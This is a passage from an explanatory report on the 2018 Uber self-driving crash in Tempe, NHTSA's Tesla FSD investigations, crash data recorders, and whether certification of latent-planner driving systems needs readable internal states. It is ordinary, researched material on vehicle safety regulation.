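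Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted the crossing, because it assumed no destination for pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while the label stayed the same.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator, because a false alarm might cause a violent manoeuvre. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

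The false predictions mattered more than the one-second delay. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped with moderate braking of 2.7 metres per second squared. At 2.5 seconds, it had about 48 metres left and needed about 42 to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. At 1.2 seconds, it had 22 metres left and needed about 40. These distances are calculated from the recorded speeds and ignore computing time. Earlier braking in the last second could still have reduced the impact speed.

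### What the readable records did and did not do

The system reported no faults during the trip, so a fault log would have been empty. Investigators found the cause in the ordinary messages between the system's parts. Uber, the developer, helped NTSB with the records. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the events and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. An Uber executive also belonged to the group that examined the automation.

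Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when this can only soften a collision. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This resembles the result of a substitution test, but it comes from the developer, and because Uber had changed many things at once, it does not show which change would have saved the woman.

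The crash happened even though the system's labels and rules were readable. Nobody was checking the labels during the drive, but Uber's engineers could have inspected the rule that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history long before the crash. The timeline doesn't explain why the label kept changing, because it records only the classifier's outputs. The NTSB's recommendations covered safety management, operator monitoring and permits for testing, but did not prescribe how driving software should represent a pedestrian.

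### The same inquiry with a latent planner

If a latent planner had driven the car, investigators could still have established its speed, the operator's behaviour and the final planned path. Questions about its predictions would have been much harder:

| Question | Uber's records | A latent planner |
|---|---|---|
| When did it detect her? | 5.6 seconds before impact | A probe could estimate when her position became readable |
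| What did it take her for? | Vehicle, unknown object or bicycle | There may be no answer, since the network need not sort objects into types |
| Where did it expect her to go? | Nowhere, or along the next lane | A decoder or probe could read the rollout, if there was one |
| Why was the prediction wrong? | A new label discarded her earlier positions | Engineers would have to edit the memory or replace components |
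| Why did it not brake sooner? | It predicted no collision, then held back for one second | Predicted costs would help, if the system logged them |

The latent planner might also have lost information about her motion, for example if new images overwrote its memory, but no log entry would have recorded when this happened.

Engineers could recompute the latent states by running the network again on the recorded images. They would need the exact software version, the contents of the network's memory and any random numbers the search had used. They could then apply probes, decoders and interventions, subject to the limitations described earlier.

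Storage is a manageable problem. A latent state of 327,680 numbers, as in the robot planner described earlier, takes up about 0.66 megabytes at two bytes per number. Saving ten such states per second for 30 seconds would take about 200 megabytes. However, a search through 9,000 four-step rollouts would produce about 24 gigabytes for a single decision, so it makes more sense to save the inputs and recompute the search.

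### What recorders must store

The event data recorder in an ordinary car stores data such as speed, braking, seat-belt use and airbag timing. US rules originally required five seconds of data before a crash, and in December 2024 the regulator adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds. In the Tempe crash, such a recorder would have shown that the car didn't brake, but not whether it had detected anyone.

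Some automated cars need a second recorder, called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires this recorder to log when the lane keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe failure. The regulation doesn't require the recorder to store a list of detected objects or their predicted paths.

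The UN's newer rules for fully automated driving also require such a recorder. Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, said the draft required recording "safety-relevant ADS performance data" (ADS means automated driving system). That wording could cover a predicted path but doesn't specifically mention one. The final amendments in June 2026 changed the data-recording specifications again, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

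### What US regulators requested from Tesla

Regulators can request far more data than a recorder is required to store. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based system that a driver must supervise. Tesla switched to an end-to-end neural network with version 12 in November 2023, according to kvynlim's unofficial technical summary, *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) / Autopilot*. The investigations cover all versions, so some incidents may involve older, hand-written planning software. The investigations do not establish whether FSD uses latent rollouts.

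One investigation concerns traffic violations, such as driving through red lights. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to include how the system perceived and classified signals and signs, whether it did so correctly, which manoeuvre it planned and what it indicated to the driver. The Tempe timeline contains similar information.

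The other investigation concerns crashes in glare, fog or dust. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA (2026) requested recorder data, vehicle logs, annotated video and drawings of the planned path with the relevant road users. It also asked about the software that detects poor visibility, including the size of its training data and how many correct and false detections it made. NHTSA did not explicitly request the driving network's weights or latent states in either letter, although in the second it broadly requested any data on the system's intended path.

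In an end-to-end system, the vehicles shown in a drawing of the planned path may come from an output that has no influence on that path, even if the drawing resembles the readable evidence from Tempe. NHTSA would need to run an intervention experiment on the system to find out whether the output affects the path.

The requests have produced some findings about perception. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The public summary doesn't separate these two faults. Tesla estimated that an update to its visibility software might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA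 believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 9 March to supply part of the traffic-violation material because the company first had to convert even ordinary records (logs, recorder data and video) into a readable format. Some data may never reach Tesla, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits it, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office.

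The public sees much less than NHTSA does. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version existed. Electrek described the record of a fatal crash for which Tesla held recorder data, video and a police report but had redacted the crash narrative and the software version. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reported a federal judge's ruling that crash narratives and software versions qualify as confidential.

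In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* again questioned what the public can learn from redacted records. Making latent states readable would not by itself let outside researchers check them.

### What certification examines

Certification for automated driving increasingly relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. In the example of the car and the van, a developer might claim that the car, when travelling at up to 10 metres per second, avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. The argument would break this down into claims that the car detects the pedestrian in time, predicts their movement correctly and brakes sufficiently, each supported by simulations, track tests and road data.

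UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is a voluntary US standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must address and leaves the design and the choice of tests largely to the developer.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers the safety of AI components in production road vehicles, including the risk from wrong outputs. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO has to review later, and not yet a full international standard.

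The most important recent change is UN Regulation 185, on automated driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. UN regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force, so approvals under this one are unlikely before 2027. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries can incorporate into their own law.

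According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to carry out monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the regulation does not set a single performance threshold.

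Neither UL 4600 nor ISO/PAS 8800 requires internal reasoning to be readable, and the published summaries of the UN rules mention no such requirement. An assessor may still need internal evidence, depending on what the developers claim. Driving tests can support the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians. If the developers also claim in the safety case that the car brakes *because* its rollout predicts a collision, they should have to show that changing the rollout changes the braking.

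### The York argument about world models

Jie Zou, a research fellow at the University of York, doubts that ordinary world models contain what a safety case needs. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that these models learn statistical patterns and predict well but are not normally designed to represent safety-relevant concepts explicitly. She says concepts such as operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty, causal dependencies and rules about acceptable behaviour often remain outside the model.

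If a developer has tested a car only in clear weather, the car has to recognise in fog that the tests no longer apply and work out what this means for safe driving. A model may have learned that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions, but Zou points out that a safety argument needs to establish how worsening visibility itself changes the risk. She proposes world models with an explicit causal structure, and regards current research on prediction as a necessary foundation for them.

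Zou identifies a real gap, and Tesla's visibility crashes illustrate it well. NHTSA is concerned that the software for detecting poor visibility did not recognise common conditions or warned the driver too late. But Zou offers no experiment showing that an explicit causal model would do better. A model can also represent a concept without making it explicit, as the probing studies found for positions and speeds, and engineers can put a speed limit for fog in a separate monitor. That monitor still needs a reliable measurement of the fog, whether or not the world model has a causal structure.

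### Whether to certify behaviour or require inspectable states

Regulators could limit certification to a vehicle's behaviour, monitoring and fallback. The Tempe crash provides good arguments for this approach. A track test with a person pushing a bicycle across the road could have exposed the fault without anyone reading a label. A better fallback might also have helped, since Uber relied on a single operator and Volvo's collision-avoidance system was inactive while Uber's system drove. Rules about behaviour also apply equally to every design, so they do not become outdated when developers change the network.

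The main weakness of this approach is that serious crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than human drivers'. A major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete. Simulations and track tests need fewer miles, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to include or a generator happened to produce.

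Inspecting a planning system's intermediate states can reveal a fault that affects many untested situations. An engineer who knows that the system discards an object's history when it relabels the object can predict trouble with wheelchairs, prams and anything else that is hard to classify. After a crash, the same information helps the developer repair the cause instead of adding one more scene to the training data.

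However, requiring named categories could make driving worse. In Tempe, the software had to assign the woman to a category, and it lost her history when it changed that category. A latent planner without categories could have kept a continuous record of her motion. Categories alone didn't cause the failure, since Uber kept them and changed the rule that discarded the history, but they allowed an error that a latent planner might not make.

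A manufacturer could easily satisfy a rule that required only a readable display by adding a decoder that has no effect on the car's path. To be useful, the rule would also have to require an intervention test. Few driving models have undergone one, so requiring it for approval now would exclude most latent planners, including any that drive more safely than the readable alternatives.

Regulators could start with a less restrictive rule that leaves developers free to choose their design but requires them to keep everything needed to replay a crash: the sensor data, the exact network, its memory and the random numbers. This would let independent investigators test the latent states after a crash, though it would not make those states readable.
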